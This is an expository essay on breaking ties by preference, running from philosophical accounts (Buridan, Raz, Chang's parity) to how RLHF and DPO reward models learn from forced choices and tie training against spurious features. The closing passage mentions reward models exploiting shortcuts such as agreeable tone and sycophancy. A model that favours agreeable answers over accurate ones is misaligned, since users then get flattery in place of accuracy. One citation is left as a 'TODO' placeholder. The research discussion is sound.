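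The same process may have affected Slovic's second experiment. The students rated the importance of the attributes a week after they first chose between the options, so someone who had chosen the faster route may have decided afterwards that time mattered more. His first experiment avoids this problem, because he decided in advance which attributes were more important, and 12 of the 14 people in a pilot survey agreed with him about the baseball players. A preference created by choosing also cannot explain why the students' first rankings already favoured batting average.

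## Does a preference give a reason to choose when other reasons are balanced?

Slovic's students readily chose between options they had matched, but some philosophers have denied that anyone can choose between things that are exactly equal. Their standard example is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that starves midway between two identical bales of hay because nothing draws it towards one more than the other. The example is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, but the puzzle is older. As Champagne notes in *Don't Be an Ass* (2015), the Persian theologian al-Ghazali had imagined a man between two equally tempting dates, and concluded that people must be able to differentiate between similar things.

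In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, part of his correspondence with the English philosopher Samuel Clarke, Leibniz held that there is no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice must rest on some reason. He applied this even to God, who would make neither of two equally good things that could not exist together. Leibniz also denied that any two things in nature are exactly alike, and recalled an acquaintance who searched a garden for two identical leaves and found none. In another work he suggested that perceptions too small to notice always incline us toward one option.

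Clarke, in *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply*, answered that this treats a person like a pair of scales, which are passive and can't move when the weights are equal. People act, and they can have a very good reason to act even when two ways of acting are equally good. For example, God might have good reasons to create two identical cubes of matter, which then have to go in one order or the other.

Clarke's distinction is enough to show why the donkey need not starve. It has a strong reason to eat, and either bale will do. The distinction doesn't explain why the donkey goes left rather than right. Leibniz thought that this must also have a reason, but the choice might have only a cause, such as a slight turn of the head.

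### Picking and choosing

In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. People *choose* when a difference in their preferences determines what they take. They *pick* when their preferences are symmetrical and they take one option anyway. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of taking one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical ones. Picking need not be trivial, because its definition requires symmetrical preferences, not low stakes. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein thinks people pick constantly, in grocery stores and even in voting booths, and that this is often sensible because picking is easier than choosing.

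On these definitions, a preference cannot break a tie between options if a person is indifferent between them. The commuter picks if the two coffee shops are alike in every way the commuter cares about. If the commuter goes to shop B because it is quiet, their preferences are not symmetrical, so they are choosing rather than picking. As with Hausman's total ranking, the shops tie only if we leave out noise.

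Champagne extends this reasoning from preferences to causes. The social theorist Jon Elster had suggested that people may pick whichever option stands out. Champagne objects that such a cause turns the pick into a choice, but this doesn't follow from the 1977 definition. Suppose sunlight falls on one of two identical soup cans and the shopper takes that one. If the shopper would have been just as happy with the other can, their preferences are still symmetrical, and the sunlight explains the pick without satisfying any preference.

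### Is liking the quiet shop a reason to go there?

Suppose that, setting aside the commuter's liking for B, the reasons for going to each shop are balanced. Philosophers disagree about what that liking contributes.

Subjectivists, such as David Sobel, think that people's reasons come from what they like and want. If the commuter likes B more, this is a reason to go to B, and their reasons as a whole favour it. This explanation is simple, but it doesn't restrict the influence of liking to ties. A reason that counts when the trips are equal should also count when B is a minute further away. Kay reports in *When Reasons Run Out* that Sobel thinks anyone who admits that liking matters in a tie will find it hard to explain why it shouldn't matter elsewhere. Subjectivism suits the additive commuter, who weighs quiet against time.

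Thomas Scanlon and Derek Parfit thought that liking something only indicates a reason to choose it. The commuter will probably enjoy coffee more in a quiet shop, and on this view that enjoyment is the reason to choose B. A task reward that ignores enjoyment therefore leaves out a reason to choose B over A.

Kay replies that liking seems to matter even when pleasure is not at stake. Someone might have to decide which of two equally painful headaches to relieve. Or a person might know they would enjoy two options equally, yet feel attracted to one and repelled by the other. It would be strange to tell this person that the attraction is irrelevant. A commuter might also know from experience that they enjoy their coffee just as much once the music starts, and still be drawn to the quiet shop.

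Another possibility is that liking works as an internal coin toss. People need some way to choose when their other reasons are balanced, and following their likes is quick and easy. This justifies having a tie-breaking rule, but the rule need not be based on liking. A rule of always going to the shop one likes *less* would break the tie just as well. Being harder to follow counts against it, but Kay points out that if a demon removed the difficulty, the two rules would be equally good. That seems wrong, because when the commuter says they felt like somewhere quiet, they are mentioning something that supports going to B, whereas a coin landing heads doesn't support either choice.

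Kay proposes a "Backup Permission", under which rationality permits a person to take an option solely because they favour it if they believe that there is no option they ought to take, or cannot rationally form a belief about which one they ought to take. Favouring the option still doesn't give them a reason to take it. Kay argues that rationality requires people to choose on some basis, so it must allow them another basis when their beliefs about what they ought to do don't provide one.

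The permission also applies to apparent ties. In Kay's example, a buyer wants an efficient car, and a reliable source wrongly says that a red car and a blue one are equally efficient. The buyer chooses the blue one for its colour. The blue car is in fact much worse, so the choice is mistaken, but it is not irrational.

Kay's view is the closest of these to the strict tie-breaker claim, except that it compares reasons instead of task reward. If the trips are equal, the commuter may go to B because they like it. If B is a minute further and the commuter concludes that they ought to go to A, liking B can no longer decide the choice. As in a lexicographic order, one extra second can then outweigh even a strong liking for quiet. Kay could avoid this by counting the pleasure of a quiet morning among the ordinary reasons, so that only the remaining attraction serves as a tie-breaker. The permission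 to choose B because they like it does not extend to the commuter in Tripathi's looser claim, who knows about the extra minute and doesn't care, unless this commuter also believes that the minute makes no difference to what they ought to do.

### Raz's peculiar reasons

Joseph Raz denied that wants are ordinary reasons. He thought that the reasons for different options often can't be compared, and that in such cases it is reasonable to take any of them, and people do what they want. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, quotes his remark that wants are then reasons, though "very peculiar reasons". Raz thought that someone who can have a pear or a banana and wants the banana would be irrational to take the pear.

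Chang considers two interpretations, the first of which is that wanting the banana gives a further reason to choose it. This is an awkward exception to Raz's view that wants are not reasons, unless the further reason is really a feature of the banana, such as its creaminess. But the creaminess was already one of the reasons for choosing the banana, so it would be counted twice.

On the second interpretation, which Chang thinks Raz probably intended, a want is more like an intention. It accompanies everything people do deliberately, including handing a wallet to a robber. Wanting the banana creates a presumption that one will take it, and going against that presumption for no reason is irrational.

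In the coffee shop example, this explains why the commuter goes to B but doesn't justify choosing B over A. The commuter wants to go to B, so it would be irrational to walk to A instead for no reason. But if they had wanted to go to A, going there would have been just as reasonable.

The tie-breaker account avoids the double-counting objection because its task reward leaves out noise, so quiet counts only once, when it breaks the tie. But Chang also argues that someone who brings in a consideration that was not previously relevant has changed the choice. On this view, the commuter has more reason to go to B in the new choice, where quiet matters, but the original options remain as balanced as before.

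### The small-improvement argument

So far the commuter's reasons have been balanced because they are equally strong. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that in many difficult choices neither option is better, yet the two are not equal. Suppose someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but they still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would have been tastier than the sorbet.

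Suppose quiet is worth between 1 and 5 minutes of travel time to the commuter, and nothing narrows this down. One trip is then better than another only if it would be better at every value in that range.

| Comparison | If quiet is worth 1 minute | If quiet is worth 5 minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet 23-minute trip with loud 20-minute trip | 2 minutes worse | 2 minutes better | Neither is better |
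| Quiet 22-minute trip with loud 20-minute trip | 1 minute worse | 3 minutes better | Neither is better |
| Quiet 22-minute trip with quiet 23-minute trip | 1 minute better | 1 minute better | The 22-minute trip is better |

The argument then has four steps:

1. The quiet 23-minute trip is neither better nor worse than the loud one.
2. The quiet 22-minute trip is better than the quiet 23-minute trip.
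3. The quiet 22-minute trip is not better than the loud one.
4. If the quiet 23-minute trip and the loud one were equal, anything better than the first would also be better than the second. By steps 2 and 3, this is false, so they are not equal.

As with a threshold, a reward function that gives each trip a single number cannot represent these judgments. It would have to give the quiet 23-minute trip and the loud one the same number, so any improvement to the quiet trip would make it better than the loud one.

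The improvement has to be large enough to rule out a failure to notice small differences. Chang says to add more cream if one dollop might fall within the margin of error. But noticing that the pie has improved isn't enough. A commuter who ignores differences of up to 3 minutes can tell that a 10-minute route is better than a 14-minute one, yet treats both as tied with a 12-minute route. Only an improvement of more than 6 minutes, twice the threshold, is certain to break a tie for this commuter. If neither option seemed better even after an improvement that large, the threshold could not be the explanation.

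### A fourth way to compare

Chang concludes that options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes how two options compare by whether their difference favours one of them and whether it has any size.

| Relation | Difference between the options | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Favours one and is greater than zero | Choose the better one |
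| Equal | Favours neither and is zero | Pick either |
| On a par | Favours neither but is greater than zero | Commit to one, or drift into it |
| Incomparable | There is no overall difference to describe | "Plump" for one, outside the guidance of reason |

Chang argues that two options can differ in value without either being better, because values differ in quality as well as amount. Such a difference sounds impossible if value works like weight. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a large slice of pie, but a normal bowl of sorbet and a normal slice of pie give very different pleasures in the same general range. She thinks two options are on a par if their values are in the same general range but very different in quality.

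One objection is that people who find neither option better may not know which is. For taste, Chang answers that the taster's own judgment determines what is tastier to them, apart from small errors. For careers, she relies on practical certainty. People can be certain enough that the kitchen lights are off to leave for work without checking, and they may be certain enough in this way that two careers are not equal and that neither is better. Her reply is more convincing for taste than for careers, since a person who has never been a lawyer could easily be wrong about which career would suit them.

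Another possible explanation is that "better" is vague. The word may have no sharp boundary, and there may be no fact about exactly how many minutes, between 1 and 5, quiet is worth to the commuter. At each exact value in that range, one trip is better or the two are equal. The table fits this explanation as well as it fits parity.

Chang replies that when it is indeterminate what someone should do, they can rationally choose arbitrarily, whereas tossing a coin between two careers would be irrational. This argument relies on a reaction that is much weaker for coffee shops, where tossing a coin seems perfectly acceptable. There may also be a different reason not to toss a coin for a career. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) argues that a reason to choose may come from the choice itself rather than from any of the options. For instance, it may matter to someone that they decide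 for themselves how to spend their working life. Their reluctance to toss a coin would then be poor evidence about how the careers compare.

### Committing to an option

When options are on a par, people can still give themselves a reason to take one. Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts about the options or from what would satisfy a person's desires, from reasons that people create by an act of will. When the given reasons are on a par, someone can put their will behind a feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That excitement then becomes an additional reason to be a philosopher, and they may now have most reason to choose that career.

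Committing differs from liking because it is a decision, and the commuter doesn't decide to like quiet. It also differs from drifting, in which a person takes an option without standing behind any of its features, as someone might go into law because it pleases their parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, although she thinks commitment makes people the particular agents they are.

This view has a problem similar to the one Chang found in Raz's. The excitement of philosophy was already a given reason, and after the commitment it counts again. Chang answers that one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, one in the facts and one in the will. Whether that avoids double counting depends on whether acts of will can create reasons. Chang argues that committing to something involves willing it to be a reason, which presupposes that one can succeed, much as stipulating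 the meaning of a word does. But this presupposition could be false. Someone who doubts that the will has this power could describe the commitment as a firm decision to act on an existing reason.

The commuter could commit to quiet mornings and so have most reason to go to B. Before committing, they had no more reason to go there than to the alternative, even if they liked it. On Chang's account, a preference that people merely find in themselves can therefore play a different role from one they commit to, though an observer may see the same trip in both cases.

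### How a chain of choices can go wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for a series of choices that serves a person badly even though each choice seems fine. Such problems arise easily when options are on a par. Suppose the commuter has a permit for the quiet 22-minute trip, and a trader offers to exchange it for the loud 20-minute trip. Neither is better, so the commuter may accept. The trader then offers the quiet 23-minute trip in exchange for the loud one. Neither of these is better either, so the commuter may accept again. The commuter now has a quiet trip that takes a minute longer than the original.

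Each permit is no worse than the one before it, but the last is worse than the first. Chang observes that "not worse than" is not transitive if options can be on a par.

Unlike the commuter with cyclic preferences, this commuter doesn't prefer any of the exchanges and may refuse at any point, so a trader can't rely on them to keep going. They could still lose the minute by drifting. Commitment would not reliably prevent this loss, because Chang allows people to undo a commitment the next moment, so the commuter could commit to speed for the first exchange and to quiet for the second.

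The commuter can prevent the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, after giving up the quiet 22-minute trip, the commuter may keep the loud one but may not exchange it for the quiet 23-minute trip. The rule limits the commuter's present choices based on their past ones, without changing their preferences.

Following such a rule can lead a person to act as if they ranked options that they actually leave unranked. By refusing the last exchange, for example, the commuter acts as if the loud trip were better than the quiet 23-minute one. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* studies a related rule and shows that some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent faces, and that the agent still avoids losses of this kind.

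The drawback is that what someone may choose depends on the past even when the future is the same. Suppose a second commuter has always had a permit for the loud trip. Both commuters now hold that permit and are offered the quiet 23-minute trip, but only the second may accept. Someone who thinks rational choice should consider only the future will find this arbitrary. It seems less arbitrary if the first commuter saw the whole series of offers in advance. They could then compare the plans, notice that one ends with a worse version of what they already have, and rule it out from the start.

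Without that foresight, it is less clear that the person has made an error. Suppose someone chooses the quiet 23-minute trip over the loud one, not knowing they could later have exchanged the loud trip for the quiet 22-minute one. They have missed a better result, but a contribution to *Why Not Subagents*, an online discussion of agents with incomplete preferences, compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

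### People with equal claims

The owner of the other coffee shop has no grounds for complaint if the commuter always favours the quiet one, but people competing for something they need might object to being passed over because of a preference. Kay's example is a choice between two equally deserving job candidates, where liking one of them seems to matter. Under the Backup Permission, an employer who thinks they have no obligation to hire either candidate in particular may hire the one they like.

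But the employer could also hold a lottery. If fairness requires one, then there is something the employer ought to do after all, and the permission does not apply. So whether an employer may choose between people based on liking depends on what fairness requires, not on the permission alone.

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires random selection and argues that a utilitarian approach is inadequate. One difficulty for such an approach arises when a single dose of medicine would give either of two patients 10 more years of life. Choosing either patient directly produces the same 10 years as holding a lottery, so adding up the benefits gives no reason to prefer the lottery. If the lottery uses any resources, adding up the benefits favors choosing directly. Yet a doctor who chose the first patient out of a liking for red hair would seem to have treated the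 second unfairly. A lottery would give both patients an equal chance of getting the dose, which they cannot share.

A single decision of this kind may do little harm if the doctor's tastes are harmless. But when many people share the same taste, the same group keeps losing. If hospitals chose between women and men as the Americans did in the experiment by Erlandsson and colleagues, men would lose about four times out of five, rather than half the time as with a coin toss, even when the people deciding had valued the two groups equally.

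Preferences are especially unhelpful for breaking ties when the people deciding are also the people affected. James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name should come first on a paper about DNA, as Stone recounts in *On Fair Lotteries* (2008). If each had wanted to be first, their preferences would not have settled the order.

People can settle a choice without picking a winner or holding a lottery. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes picking and randomising from deferring and judging, and suggests that each is appropriate in some situations. For example, two friends who can't agree on a restaurant might defer to a third, which would be fair without a coin toss.

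Parity makes fairness harder to judge. Suppose one candidate for a university job is better at research and the other at teaching, and one more published article would not make the researcher the better candidate. Then their claims are not equal, so an argument for lotteries between equal claims does not directly apply. The department could instead commit to research, as Chang allows. But if it does so after meeting the candidates, someone who simply likes one candidate can commit to whatever that candidate does best. Committing before the applications arrive would be fairer.

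## What happens when a learning system mistakes a tie-breaker for a difference in value?

A person may break a tie in favour of something they like without being willing to give up anything for it. A system that learns from the choice usually receives only a record of which option the person picked. Companies train language models on large numbers of such records, many of which compare answers that are about equally good.

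### From human choices to rewards

Developers have a language model write two answers to a prompt, and a human judge picks the better one. In RLHF, the developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly without moving too far from its original behaviour.

The fit normally uses the Bradley–Terry model again. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge picks A is

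1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same formula without a separate reward model. It compares how likely the trained model and the original model are to produce an answer, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and treats β times this logarithm as the answer's reward. (This β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. It is not the rationality coefficient.)

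Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) point out in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that conventional datasets don't let judges call a tie. In one example from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, someone wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer is a question about what kind of running interests them, and the other is a question about what kind of program they are looking for. The average difference between the answers' scores was 0.003 across ten reward models trained on this dataset, but the judge still had to pick a winner.

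### A 60–40 split

Suppose judges compare many pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this split when exp(r_long − r_short) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if the judges had picked the longer answers 60% of the time because they thought them slightly better. Like softmax in general, the formula can represent a preference only as a difference in value.

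The mistake matters when the reward model scores answers that are not tied. Suppose only half the pairs are ties. In the other half, one answer is better by 2 units of reward, and judges pick it 88% of the time whatever its length. The better answer is longer in half of these pairs. If the reward model is additive, with a score for quality plus a fixed bonus for being longer, the bonus that best fits all the choices is about 0.28. The model then ranks a longer answer above a shorter one that is better by 0.2, even though these judges, like the lexicographic commuter, use length only to break ties.

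Training can also exaggerate a mild lean. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give a formula for the ideal result of DPO. If a share p of judges pick the first of two answers, training multiplies the model's odds of producing it rather than the second by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, a 60–40 split in favor of the longer answer multiplies its odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally produced the two answers equally often would produce the longer one 98% of the time that it produced either.

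### Models with room for a tie

Statisticians have had models with a third outcome since the 1960s. The two best known give each option a strength λ = exp(r), so that the Bradley–Terry probability of A winning is λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967,

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / ((λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A))

The number ν is at least 1 and multiplies the strength of the rival, which makes an outright win less likely for both options. The remaining probability is that of a tie. If ν is 1, the factor ν² − 1 is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

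Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge may not perceive a small difference. In terms of rewards, A's chance of winning in their model is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − ln ν))), so A's lead must exceed a threshold of ln ν for A to win more than half the time. Hüyük and colleagues used a version of this formula for each criterion, with the threshold as slack, but when two options tie on one criterion, their model compares them on the next instead of recording the tie.

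Davidson's model of 1970 uses a different expression:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths. Relative to their sum, it is largest when they are equal, so ties are most likely then. The parameter ν sets how common ties are and can be any number from 0 upwards, with 0 giving Bradley–Terry again. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list the model's convenient properties, including that the odds among comparisons that don't end in a tie are λ_A to λ_B, exactly as in Bradley–Terry, and that a tie counts as half a win for each option when estimating the strengths.

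Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that equal options tie half the time. These values give the following probabilities:

| Reward gap in A's favour | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 0.41 | 33% / 48% / 18% | 30% / 49% / 20% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |

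When judges report a tie, their lean towards length doesn't enter the data. Neither model describes how they would have broken it.

### Adding ties to the training data

Liu and colleagues calculated what happens when judges who would call ties according to the Rao–Kupper model have to pick a winner instead, assuming they pick at random. Equal answers correctly get equal rewards, but the fitted gaps between unequal answers are too small. With ν = 3, for example, a true gap of 2 comes out as about 1.6. If the judges favour longer answers when they break ties, as Slovic's students favoured the more important attribute, equal answers also get unequal rewards.

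A correction for the shrinkage seemed to help. Two larger language models compared answers from a small model trained with the correction and one trained by ordinary DPO. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model's answers 56% and 54% of the time. Liu and colleagues also wanted to train on reported ties, but human-labelled ones were scarce, so they had the two larger models label ties in Anthropic's dataset. One found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs and the other found 3,553, which suggests that the standard for "equally good" was not very consistent between them.

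Developers often discarded pairs with similar answers, and Chen and colleagues cite the team behind Meta's Llama 3 as an example. To test whether this was wise, the researchers had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They ran a similar test on summaries.

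Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse, which supports the practice of discarding them. But when the pairs were labeled as ties and DPO used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula, performance stayed about the same as without ties, and the trained model stayed closer to the original.

The model trained only on clear pairs usually gave one translation in a new tied pair a probability near 1 of being better. With the Rao–Kupper formula and β = 0.1, it classified 33% of tied pairs as ties, compared with 72% for the model trained on labelled ties. *TODO* (2024) also added ties to DPO as a third label, and tested the method on two other language models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B.

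### Correct labels and irrelevant features

Later work used ties both to record equality and to remove leanings. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) divides the features of an answer into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only accompany good answers in the training data. The paper proves that DPO "generically" gives weight to spurious features if they differ on average between preferred and rejected answers, or if they correlate with causal features. This can happen even when the labels are correct and data is plentiful.

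The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that no feature is an exact combination of the others, and that changing a spurious feature alone never changes which answer people prefer. It also assumes that the differences in reward between winners and losers, called margins, are small enough that a straight line can approximate the logistic curve.

Correct labels can lead to the wrong weights. A label records which answer is better but not by how much. Under the straight-line approximation, DPO amounts to fitting weights to give every winner the same margin, as nearly as possible. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 unit of quality in half the pairs and by 3 units in the other half. In both halves, the better answer is one unit longer in 90% of the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest.

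Quality alone would give very unequal margins, and length helps to even them out. The best weights are about 0.59 per unit of quality and 0.66 per unit of length, so the worse answer gets the higher reward when the better one leads by only 1 unit of quality and is shorter. This affects 5% of the training pairs, but it would affect 45% of pairs once people use the system if the better answer is shorter in 90% of them. More training data with the same proportions wouldn't help, because it would give the same weights.

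However, "generically" excludes some important cases. The equations give length no weight if the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality, or if the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward that depends only on the causal features. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) therefore overstate the result in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* when they summarise it as covering every feature that correlates with true value in training. The calculation also assumes small margins. With the exact loss and unlimited training, the model in the example would eventually rank every pair correctly, so the calculation describes only a model whose training stops earlier.

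### Balanced labels

To reduce the weight on spurious features, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose "tie training". Developers collect pairs of equally good answers and add them to the ordinary data, either picking the winner at random or including each pair twice with opposite winners. The loss function stays the same.

These labels add noise, but they also shrink the reward gap between tied answers. Suppose the model gives the longer of two tied answers a reward 2 units higher. A label in favour of the longer answer widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, because the model already predicted that result. The opposite label narrows it with a strength of 0.88. On average the gap shrinks until it reaches zero, where the two effects cancel. Both answers have the same quality, so the ties don't directly change the weight the model gives to quality.

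In the example above, suppose ties make up 30% of the data and the tied answers differ by one unit of length. The weights become about 0.69 for quality and 0.35 for length, and the model ranks every pair correctly, including those where the better answer is shorter.

The main experiment used descriptions of hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined how good a hotel was, while seven other attributes, such as building age, lobby size and street number, did not. In training, better hotels almost always had more attractive values of these other attributes. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues trained a small version of Llama on 5,000 correctly labelled pairs, with or without ties as an additional 30% of the final dataset, and tested it on 2,000 pairs of each kind:

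| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ties with little useful contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties with strong contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

In the strongest ties, one hotel had the best values of all seven irrelevant attributes and the other had the worst. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the amount alone can't explain the difference between 77% and 87%. A separate test found that adding ties had diminishing returns. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy rose by 11 points with ties as 10% of the data and by 22 points with ties as half of it.

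A simpler neural network gave similar results. When it was trained without ties, its accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

All these experiments used artificial data in which the researchers knew which options were equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, readers asked how the method would work when people can judge only how good an answer looks. The reply was that tie training does not help find true ties. It can't correct mistakes that even careful judges make, but it can reduce the weight on features that impress only careless judges.

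Developers could instead examine each near-tie and label the slightly better answer. Thornley and colleagues object that this takes more work and that irrelevant features are especially likely to influence close judgments. The judge's tie-breakers would then enter the data as differences in quality. Developers could also look for pairs in which the better answer is shorter, but too many of these would teach the model to dislike length. Balanced ties don't have this effect because they stop changing the weight on length once it reaches zero.

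### Which ties to train on

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both answers the same reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore first train the model on ordinary comparisons, then choose the ties in which its two rewards differ most. Choosing them only requires running the model on each pair. They prove that, for small changes to the training data, no other rule based on these differences does better on average, provided the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary data.

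They tested the method on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the second, the safe answer to a prompt was always the right choice, but it also usually contained more blue diamonds. Each tie consisted of a safe answer with its diamonds and the same answer without them. From 2,000 available ties, the researchers added 500 to the training data:

| Accuracy with the correlation reversed | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties |
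|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

With all 2,000 ties, emoji accuracy on pairs like those in training fell from 96% to 93%. Some loss is unsurprising, because the diamonds did help predict the right answer in those pairs. A method that needed more computation, estimating each tie's effect on the whole model, did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis.

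Selection requires an existing pool of ties, and the researchers built theirs by changing attributes they already knew were irrelevant. They leave open how to build a useful pool when nobody knows which attribute is causing the problem.

### When the difference is somebody's taste

Building age is irrelevant in the hotel experiments because the designers decided that it was. For a traveller who likes new buildings, changing a hotel's age can change which hotel they prefer, so the assumption about spurious features is false for that traveller.

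An assistant that recommends coffee shops would have the same problem. It would learn to ignore how noisy a shop is if the labels for equally distant shops were balanced, just as it would if those shops were labelled equal. It would then be as likely to recommend a loud shop as a quiet one to the commuter who prefers quiet.

This can happen without anyone deciding that noise is irrelevant. Varied ties can reduce the weight on features the developers can't name, which Thornley and colleagues consider an advantage. But the same process also removes tastes the developers haven't thought of. Selecting the ties where a model leans most could remove them faster, because those may be the ties where it has learned a taste most clearly.

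Keeping the original labels doesn't solve the problem either. A 60–40 split could mean that every judge leans slightly towards long answers, or that 60% of judges always pick the long answer and 40% always pick the short one. In the second case, neither a reward gap of 0.41 nor the gap of zero that balanced labels produce describes any of the judges.

Developers therefore need to know who made each choice, and whether that person will use the system. They could also make some further observations:

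| Observation | If length is irrelevant to the user | If length is the user's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Show the user tied answers on many subjects, in random order | No steady lean towards either length | A steady lean |
| Tell the user that both answers contain the same information | Any lean disappears | The lean remains |
| Ask whether the system should follow the lean | No | Yes |

The second observation matters because people may pick long answers believing they are more thorough. In that case they care about thoroughness, and length is only a sign of it.

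Liu and colleagues describe a way of collecting labels that would keep most of this information, although they use it only to analyse forced choices. Judges first say whether one answer is better or the two are tied. If the two are tied, they say which they would pick. A developer could use balanced labels for these ties when training the reward that all users share, and store each user's picks separately. The picks would decide only between options that the shared reward scores equally or nearly equally, so a taste for long answers would not outweigh a clear difference in quality.

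Detecting a 60–40 lean in one person with reasonable reliability takes about 200 tied pairs, far more than most users would want to judge, though strong tastes can be detected with much less data. Combining many people's choices makes a lean easy to detect but doesn't show whose taste it is.

Building a user's preference into a reward can be risky even when the preference is steady and sincere. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models exploit. A user might knowingly prefer answers that agree with them and ask for them. If two answers are equally accurate, choosing the more agreeable one doesn't reduce accuracy. But if training turns this preference into a fixed bonus, the system will also choose agreeable answers that are slightly less accurate, which the user may never have wanted.
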